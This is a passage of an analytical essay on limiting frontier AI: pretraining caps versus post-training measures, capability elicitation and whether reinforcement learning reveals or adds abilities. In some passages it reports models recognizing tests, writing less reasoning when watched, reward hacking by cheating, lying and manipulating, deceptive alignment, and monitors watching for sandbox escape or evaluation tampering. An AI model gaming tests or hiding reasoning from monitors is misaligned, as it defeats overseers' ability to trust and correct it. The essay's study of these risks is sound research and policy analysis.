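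Kaplan adds new figures from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5 has the smallest base model and scored 3.19, compared with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He takes this as preliminary evidence that a stronger base model learns the intended behavior more readily from alignment training. If so, pairing weak base models with heavy reinforcement learning would give up some safety.

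Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was in a test, which may partly explain its good score. But recognizing a test could also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test heeded warnings more reliably in real use than in similar tests. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which gives some reason to trust the order of the four Claude scores, if not their exact values.

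The larger weakness is that these audits compare base models of different strength, while Kaplan's argument concerns the amount of reinforcement learning. A direct test would train copies of one base model in the same environments, give each copy a different amount of reinforcement learning, and audit them all. The theory for such work is only starting to appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the debate. Kaplan's mechanism is plausible and supported by real incidents, but nobody can yet say how much risk a given amount of extra training would add.

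Kaplan also has to answer Pachocki's fear that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan concedes the trend and adds that his own company's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its reasoning when asked to. He replies that monitor models can also get stronger, and can watch for specific misconduct such as breaking out of an isolated test environment or tampering with an evaluation. This works for misconduct that leaves traces in a model's actions. Pachocki's concern still stands for unwritten reasoning, because even a better monitor cannot read what the model never writes down.

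### What Kaplan would measure, and who would check

Kaplan would keep loss as an early-warning tool and add three measures of the finished system: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because Pachocki's common limits could also use measures other than loss. They differ over which number should be grounds for stopping a developer. Neither 机器之心 nor IT之家 reports a score at which Kaplan would have developers stop, so his plan, like Pachocki's, still has no initial limit.

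The research measure is meant to catch the feedback loop that Pachocki fears. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated this loop inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz stresses that the speed-up is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. In the table, the November internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. A limit that applied only at release would not have covered that internal model, which Anthropic was already using.

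For this reason Kaplan wants embedded evaluators, outside auditors who can test unreleased models with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. The auditors will also need better tests, since METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026).

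Kaplan also supports a delay between finishing a model and using it to build its successor, which would give evaluators time to work. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day delay for each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei has asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, objects that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Embedded evaluators could check both the delay and the exemptions if they can see records of how staff use the model. Even then, two weeks is a short time to find out what a new model can do with good elicitation.

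### Ability that the tests did not bring out

A limit on the finished system applies to the ability the system shows or that evaluators can elicit. Suppose developers had adopted a limit of 140 on AECI in early 2024. GPT-4o, which scored 127, would have passed. Later that year, OpenAI's reasoning training produced o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5. The limit would have caught o1 if OpenAI had to test every new version. It would have failed if the rule required only one test per base model, or if OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights and someone else had worked out the reasoning method.

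A margin would have helped only if it was at least 22 points. To stay below 140 after the gains that led to o3, a model in GPT-4o's position would have needed a score of 118 or less, so the rule would have had to block GPT-4o itself. Developers in early 2024 had no reason to choose a margin of 22 points over 5 or 50.

An index also averages over the benchmarks it contains. A model could gain a dangerous skill that none of them tests, and its score would hardly change. Pachocki warns that developers may not be testing for the next important abilities. Developers also get the score only after they have finished the reinforcement learning that Kaplan considers risky, when someone could already steal or misuse the capable model it produced.

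Loss can help with part of this problem even if it never serves as a limit. When two models from the same company get similar scores but one has a much lower loss, evaluators have reason to suspect that the lower-loss model has more latent capability, and to spend more of their time and compute testing it before they accept its score.

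## The case for bringing abilities out early

Evaluators who suspect that a model has latent capability could look for it and publish what they find while models are still fairly weak. Paul Christiano argued for this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). He headed the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team was testing language model agents, which are models in scaffolds that let them carry out a task step by step. It had to decide how much to publish. Some researchers feared that publishing would draw money and ideas into the field and bring dangerous AI sooner. Christiano accepted that it might, but thought publishing would still reduce the risk considerably.

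### Knowing about abilities and speeding them up

Christiano makes two independent claims. The first is that knowing what models can do is valuable. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and governments react largely to what AI can already do. Even a careful company can go wrong if, for example, it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers have since found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test.

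Christiano guesses that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". He also estimates that the benefits of sharing information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the faster progress it causes, though he calls this a wild guess.

His other claim is that speeding up progress on agents themselves is neutral or perhaps good. He thought that if companies were spending billions on larger models in 2023 but only millions on agents, a large overhang would build up, which he compares to dry tinder. Once agents became profitable, investors would rush in and find all the easy improvements at once. Earlier work would use up some of those improvements, so later progress would be slower.

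He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, gives back half a day later, and he finds anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also thinks that later days are worth more, because safety researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. Let r be the number of days given back and w the value of a later day compared with a day now. The trade is worthwhile if

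r × w > 1.

If r is 0.5, bringing abilities out early has a net benefit only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a day now. Christiano estimates that a later day is worth "probably 2x" as much for technical safety work, which only breaks even, but he expects the value of time for policy to double several times over, so he is ambivalent about the claim.

The value of r also depends on how neglected the work is. It must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day. Only neglected areas can have a high r, and agents are no longer neglected now that leading companies concentrate on them. By Christiano's reasoning, general work on agents probably has a lower r today than in 2023.

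He wanted evaluators to share tasks, results and what they learned about agents' strengths and weaknesses, even if this helped others build slightly better agents. But he would "strongly discourage" people from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, since companies were already looking for the same improvements. He also wrote that if the elicitation gap was so large that the right scaffold could already make existing models transformative, the priority would be to notice this and slow down progress past GPT-4.

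### A weaker model in a better scaffold

Christiano also thinks that, for the same level of ability, a system is safer if more of the ability comes from the scaffold and less from the model. Suppose two systems both show 50 points. One is a modest model in an excellent scaffold and could reach 55. The other is a stronger model in a crude scaffold and could reach 75. Users see no difference, but the second system could still gain 25 points and the first only 5.

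The first system is also easier to oversee. To move a company's records to a new database, an agent might write a plan, have the model carry out each step, and check the result before continuing. A person can read the plan and stop the work between steps. A stronger model might do much of that planning internally, where nobody can read it. Christiano adds that weaker models are less likely to be deceptively aligned, or to behave well in training while pursuing their own aims. He links this risk to the complexity of whatever developers train end to end, by adjusting the whole system according to its final results.

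He even thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, because they would choose steps a human would approve of rather than maximize a measurable score. This depended on developers continuing to build agents out of readable pieces.

### Habryka's forecast

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that they would. In a reply to the post, he wrote that breaking tasks into pieces, as the AutoGPT scaffold did, improved performance on almost nothing. He expected companies to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which he considered one of the worst ways to build agents that people could audit or align. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good, so he was rejecting only Christiano's claim about speeding up agents.

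Another reader cited Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose developers had shown that the separate parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that a company like OpenAI would get most of the benefit from reinforcement learning. Christiano offered to bet on the trend. He expected a widening gap between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning, and its results with tools. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences".

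Habryka was right about the training. Reinforcement learning gave OpenAI its large gains with o1 and o3. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reports that by late 2025 "an entire supply chain of companies" was building practice environments for this training. METR's experiment with GPT-4 is also consistent with this, since post-training helped far more than work on the scaffold.

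But Christiano was right about much of what the training produced. Reasoning models improved by writing out longer chains of thought, as he had bet they would. Christiano also predicted that models would use tools made for people, and the practice environments in Patel's account teach them to use web browsers and Excel. Companies used the method Habryka expected, but the resulting systems still worked in readable steps for a while.

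Written reasoning has become a less reliable way to oversee a model. Habryka predicted in 2023 that it would become less faithful as models improved, and later added that a model needs it only for problems at the edge of its ability. OpenAI's findings on unwritten reasoning are consistent with this. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

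Christiano's hope about reward hacking has also not come true. In his November 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

All this weakens the case for speeding up agents much more than it weakens the case for understanding them. If reinforcement learning is now the most powerful form of elicitation, bringing abilities out early means doing more of the training that Christiano trusted least in 2023. Evaluators can still avoid most of this problem by training a copy of the model for testing and never releasing that copy.

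### Work that others would soon do anyway

In another reply to Christiano's post, a commenter tried to separate harmless early work from harmful early work, using the example of ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. If somebody was going to build such an agent within weeks of a model's release, a controlled test beforehand could only help. The argument doesn't cover a better agent that nobody else would have tried, or one that arrives much earlier than it otherwise would have.

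Nobody knows which ideas others will have, so many cases are unclear. Companies also watch one another, so each could build something dangerous because it expects the others to, and all of them could truthfully say it was inevitable.

Christiano thinks most of the relevant ideas would have been found anyway. Several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. Developers also invented tools like AutoGPT several times. This is good evidence that no single publication was essential, but weaker evidence that publication didn't affect timing. Christiano says chain of thought failed to spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. Even an inevitable idea can go unused for years, and someone who develops it during that time brings the ability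 forward.

The objection therefore supports ordinary elicitation more strongly than inventive elicitation. Evaluators add little to the pace of progress when they try prompts, tools and fine-tuning that outsiders will soon try anyway, but they may add a good deal if they invent a new training method, even if they only meant to measure the model properly.

### Cotra's survey

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, faced this question as a funder at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language models and agents could do in the real world. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many people can take a risky step alone. The most optimistic person may take it even if most of the others think it harmful. So she asked others for their views first and reported the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (requests for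 proposals).

Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Cotra asked for their overall view, leaving aside whether the money could be better spent, and they answered as follows.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 30 people who replied, 25 (83%) gave favorable answers. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favor. Support was less enthusiastic than it appears from the total, since only 16 people had a positive first instinct and 11 felt torn.

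Cotra chose the survey's recipients herself, though she tried to include the main schools of thought. In her invitation, she said she thought the benefits outweighed the harm of faster progress. The survey wasn't anonymous, and one reader objected that an independent party should have run it, because Cotra had influence over funding in the respondents' field. She also disclosed that she is married to Christiano, which made his evaluation team ineligible for the money.

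The survey also asked about a particular program, which Cotra (2023) announced in November 2023 in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. One request was for benchmarks of agents and the other was for wider studies of real-world impact. Projects to build more capable agents were not eligible. Habryka, who leaned positive, said he would object if the money paid for something like a $5 million training run on game environments, but not if it paid for fine-tuning runs under about $1 million. The survey result is therefore decent evidence that safety specialists supported measuring capabilities in 2023, but hardly any evidence that they wanted agents to improve faster.

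### Soares's case for limits first

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four who answered "No idea". He agreed that seeing what models can do is more or less necessary, but he thought evaluations might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also doubted that anyone would know what to do with accurate results, writing, "I don't think we have any workable plan for reacting".

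He expected that once dangerous abilities arrived, developers would do one of two things. They might carry on, perhaps training models in ways that made inspection tools ineffective. Or they might see the danger, slow down drastically and look for another route to advanced technology, such as copying human brains in software. If the second outcome is the good one, he reasoned, people should start on it now by putting hard limits on the current kind of AI and developing alternatives. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

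Events in 2026 partly support Soares's view. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, so a measurement did lead to action. But the safety testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says, much as Soares had said three years earlier, that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately across the industry.

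Soares's order of events has its own difficulty, because somebody has to agree to the limits. Christiano expected governments to act mainly on abilities that already existed, and demand for limits grew as those abilities became obvious. He told an audience in November that the flood of mathematical results in October was "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Without such demonstrations, hard limits would probably have had little support outside the safety field.

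Christiano himself now wants a kind of limit. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) goes further and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and negotiate an international slowdown. Early elicitation would still have a purpose under either proposal, because pausing new models does not change the latent capability of existing ones.

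### When early elicitation makes progress smoother

Bringing abilities out early shrinks the gap (G) in the formula S = A − G, but the results may attract investment that makes ability (A) grow faster. The table compares three cases over five years, using invented figures. In the first, the gap grows until someone closes it all at once. In the other two, developers bring out new ability as it arises.

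| | Gap closed all at once in year 5 | Abilities brought out early | Brought out early, with extra investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in A per half-year | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rise in S per half-year, before any jump | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Jump at the end of year 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total rise in S over five years | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Time until S has risen by 35 | 5 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |

If a model becomes dangerous after a rise of 35 points, eliciting its abilities early removes the jump but brings the danger forward by a year and a half. The extra investment brings it forward by another year, so people can have less time even when progress is smoother.

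Which case is best depends on what people would do with the five years. Larsen and colleagues note that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. A society that prepared for dangers before seeing them might do better with the gap left alone, while one that reacted only to abilities it had seen would be unprepared when the jump came. Christiano's case depends on people tending to react only to what they have seen.

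For early elicitation to make progress smoother, the extra investment it attracts must also raise attainable ability gradually. A gain of two points every six months is much less disruptive than a sudden gain of 20. But investors might instead fund one very large pretraining run that adds 25 points at once, and early elicitation would then cause a bigger jump than the one it prevented.

Elicitation skill also carries over from one model to the next, as one of Christiano's readers noted. A company with a good scaffold and a well-tested post-training method can apply both to its next base model, so more of the gain from pretraining reaches users on the day of release. With less skill, people would take months to discover what the new model could do, which would spread out the rise but leave a larger gap in the meantime. Early elicitation therefore gives smooth progress only if pretraining also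 advances in small steps, which may no longer be the case after the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. A pretraining cap would help by preventing sudden rises in latent ability while elicitation keeps the gap small.

Elicitation must also find most of the gap that outsiders could find. If evaluators bring out 5 points of a 20-point gap and say they have tested the model thoroughly, the other 15 can still appear suddenly, and people will be less prepared because they trusted the test.

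Evaluators can get some of the benefit of bringing abilities out early without speeding up products. If they elicit a model's abilities privately, they learn what it can do, while what ordinary users see stays the same. The gap remains, but the developer knows its approximate size and can prepare safeguards for it. Evaluators could do this by spending far more on inference compute than any customer would. One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that this could show evaluators the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, at much higher cost.

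Secrecy would keep this work from influencing governments and the public, the effect Christiano values most. His evaluation team tried a compromise in 2023. It published how many of the agents it tested completed each task, but not the details of how it had built the agents. This showed readers what agents could do while giving companies less of a ranking to compete over.

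## Whether later training reveals ability or adds it

Pachocki's cap on pretraining works as he intends only if later training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. If reinforcement learning adds new ones, the cap does not firmly limit what the final model can do, and even a perfect search of the base model would not reveal the added abilities in advance. Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after the training and comparing the results.

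### One success in a hundred, or in a billion

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate of a single attempt to 90%, making a nearly useless model dependable. This training would only have revealed an ability the base model already had, because anyone who could check the answers would probably have found a correct one by running the base model 256 times.

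If p, the base model's chance of success on each attempt, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about one in four million. An even chance of success would take about 690 million attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 7 trillion tokens, more than the 6 trillion in the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3. Training that makes such a success reliable adds the ability for any practical purpose, although the base model's chance was never exactly zero.

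The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 8% of the problems yield at least one success to reinforce, which is enough to learn from over thousands of problems. If the chance is one in a billion, there is almost never a success to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that this family of methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

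That result limits what later training can achieve less than it may seem to, because training changes the model's chances of success. Suppose a problem takes nine steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in a billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 39% of the time. The training only made each step more reliable, but the model now regularly produces solutions that would almost never turn up in samples from the base model.

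### A definition that depends on the budget

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines the distinction using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviors inside that set more likely, and as creation if it changes the set. Evaluators usually call both elicitation, so "revealing" and "adding" are less confusing names. The definition needs budgets because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so without them nearly everything would already be in the set.

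Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good responses while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of response y, R(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model gives the response a probability of

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses, a and b, this gives

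ln(q(a)/q(b)) = ln(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

A rare response can therefore become more likely than a common one if its advantage in reward, divided by β, outweighs its lower starting probability. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the base model is right 1% of the time. The first term, the base model's log odds of a right answer, is ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. The trained model is then right 22% of the time with β at 0.3 and 89% of the time with β at 0.15. A modest change in one training setting can thus produce a capability jump from an ability the base model already had.

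Even a one-in-a-billion answer would become common under the formula if β were below about 0.048. But the formula describes an optimum over all possible responses, and in real training the model learns only from the responses it produces.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. Some behaviors are already common, and training only stabilizes them. Others are rare but appear in repeated sampling, and a reward can make them common. Others lie behind a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long problems or work with tools. Getting past the barrier requires changing how the model produces its attempts, such as by adding a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for partial progress, or feedback from an environment. If the model has no realistic route to a behavior, someone has to supply new information. On this account, the name of a training method doesn't determine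 whether it adds an ability or reveals one. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add an ability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only reveal one.

The authors offer no standard way to measure accessible support, and its boundary, like attainable ability, moves with the budget.

### What base models solve with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics they started from base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave them no worked examples in the prompt.

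One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
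|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt scores on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly. On new problems, training closed about 31% of the gap between the base model's score with one attempt and its score with 256. Better training could therefore raise single-attempt scores much further without adding new abilities.

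Nearly all the problems that the trained models solved were also ones that the models could solve before that training. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model could also solve 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved. The trained model's range probably narrowed partly because it concentrated on fewer approaches, but making its output more random did not restore the lost problems.

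Later work supports this for short training runs and for factual recall. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' advantage was large up to about 64 attempts and narrowed toward 256, as one would expect if training made facts the models already stored easier to recall.

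Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Post-training can therefore add ability when it brings in information from outside the model.

### Lucky answers, longer training and tools

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter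 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another language model check the reasoning in each attempt several times.

The base model caught up on the usual measure as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter one for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it disappeared on another that included a lot of physics, which the training had not covered.

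Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer could improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, rewarding right answers will, on average, make sound reasoning more common.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. That is a very small sample, and the automatic checker in the later study can make mistakes. Their programming results are stronger evidence against the guessing objection, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck, and the base model caught up there too. However, Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron project, which found a lasting advantage for its trained model on a newer version of the same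 programming benchmark.

Another reply is that the training in these experiments was too short and too narrow. The team behind ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suspected that earlier runs had stopped before the models could explore properly, and had often covered only one subject. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in pass@k. The breadth of training may matter as much as its length. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six subjects, and its 32-billion-parameter model outscored its base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested.

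The choice of training problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered average pass@256, while training on problems near the limit of the model's ability let the model solve some that the base model never had. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but within reach. This would explain much of the disagreement, because training on problems that are too easy or too hard will produce little new ability.

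The clearest difference appears when models use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could use its tools. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks. Training had mostly reinforced strategies that the base model already had, and the main improvement was in how the agent used the information it retrieved. As in the nine-step example, making familiar steps more reliable can allow a model to complete a whole task for the first time.

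### Better reasoning without any training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the effect of reinforcement learning from a base model without training it, which should be possible if reinforcement learning only makes a model's likelier solutions even likelier. They raised the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaled the results, which greatly favors responses the model was already likely to give.

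Karan and Du's power sampling differs from the common method of lowering a model's temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model can write only three two-token responses: "ab" with probability 40%, and "ba" and "bb" with 30% each. Low-temperature sampling chooses the opening token first. "b" leads with 60%, and raising the odds to the fourth power makes it the opening 84% of the time, so "ab" falls to about 16%. Power sampling applies the same power to complete responses, so "ab" rises to 61%. In a reasoning problem, this helps the model avoid an opening that has many possible continuations but no especially good one.

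There are too many possible long responses to list, so the sampler writes a draft, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to it. It repeats this many times as the response grows. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions.

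| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampler receives no information about whether an answer is right, so any improvement it produces must come from the base model. In mathematics, it recovered 87% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. On these tests, much of the apparent effect of training was therefore the effect of sampling answers less randomly.

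Power sampling used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster, with similar accuracy, by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. A better algorithm can thus bring out an ability with an amount of computation that was previously too small, without changing the model.

On harder problems, sampling alone recovered much less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on AIME with two base models and found no consistent gain over taking the most probable token each time. Reinforcement learning beat power sampling by roughly 5 to 14 points. The test may understate what the base models can do, because the sampler handled long responses poorly, and the share of responses that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

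They then had the smaller base model, with 4 billion parameters, write the solutions, and replaced its token with the trained version's only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. They differed at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone was right in 10.0% of attempts, the trained model in 19.3%, and the combination in 18.4%. Replacing a few hundred tokens per solution recovered about 90% of the gain. Even just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%.

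These results suggest that the base model can carry out most of a solution once the trained model has supplied the right choices at certain points. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at those points instead, the score reached only 14.7%. Training had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make, even if that knowledge affected only a small part of the text.

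### How much reinforcement learning can teach

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of the process. Reinforcement learning with a simple pass or fail provides at most one bit per complete attempt, which is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for reasoning problems and may be less than one per million for agents working on long tasks. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available for a given amount of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

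A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average, and if it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the average is practically zero. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

For Olmo 3, eight attempts at each of the roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts would provide at most 840,000 bits of information, or about 105 kilobytes. The main pretraining stage would provide more than 2 terabytes at 3 bits per token.

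The small totals make it unlikely that reinforcement learning could teach a model a whole new field of factual knowledge, but they don't rule out adding a particular skill. Picking one possibility out of a billion takes only about 30 bits, so a few well-placed successes can be enough if they come in stages and each one makes the next more likely. Game-playing programs, for example, have reached superhuman strength at Go and other games through reinforcement learning.

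Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and that scores for partial success would provide more information. He also grants that one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits of random web text. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow ability. Pretraining gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 many skills that their developers discovered only after release, and he expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning. If he is right, the abilities it adds will mostly be ones developers chose to train. A jump would then be less surprising to the company, though not necessarily to a government that doesn't know what the company is training. Training could still improve related skills unintentionally, for example if training in software engineering also made a model better at hacking.

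Companies also supply information that the base model never had. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning works only if the model has some initial chance of success, and that AI companies create this chance by buying huge numbers of worked examples from human experts. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Training on these examples can give the model some chance of completing a task, and reinforcement learning can then make it succeed reliably.

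### What may change at the frontier

Most of these experiments trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters for days or weeks on math problems with a single final answer. Wen and colleagues attribute the small model sizes to the cost of training. Leading companies run reinforcement learning for much longer, on many more subjects, with tools and expert examples. The small-model studies closest to these conditions most often found new ability, so Yue and colleagues' main result probably understates what frontier training adds. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model.

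Starting with a larger base model could lead later training to add more new ability or less. In the six-subject experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model kept solving more logic puzzles as its attempts increased, while the 7-billion-parameter model leveled off at around 32 attempts. This suggests that a stronger base gives reinforcement learning more to build on. But a model that has learned more in pretraining has less to learn afterward, so more of its later gains may come from making existing skills reliable.

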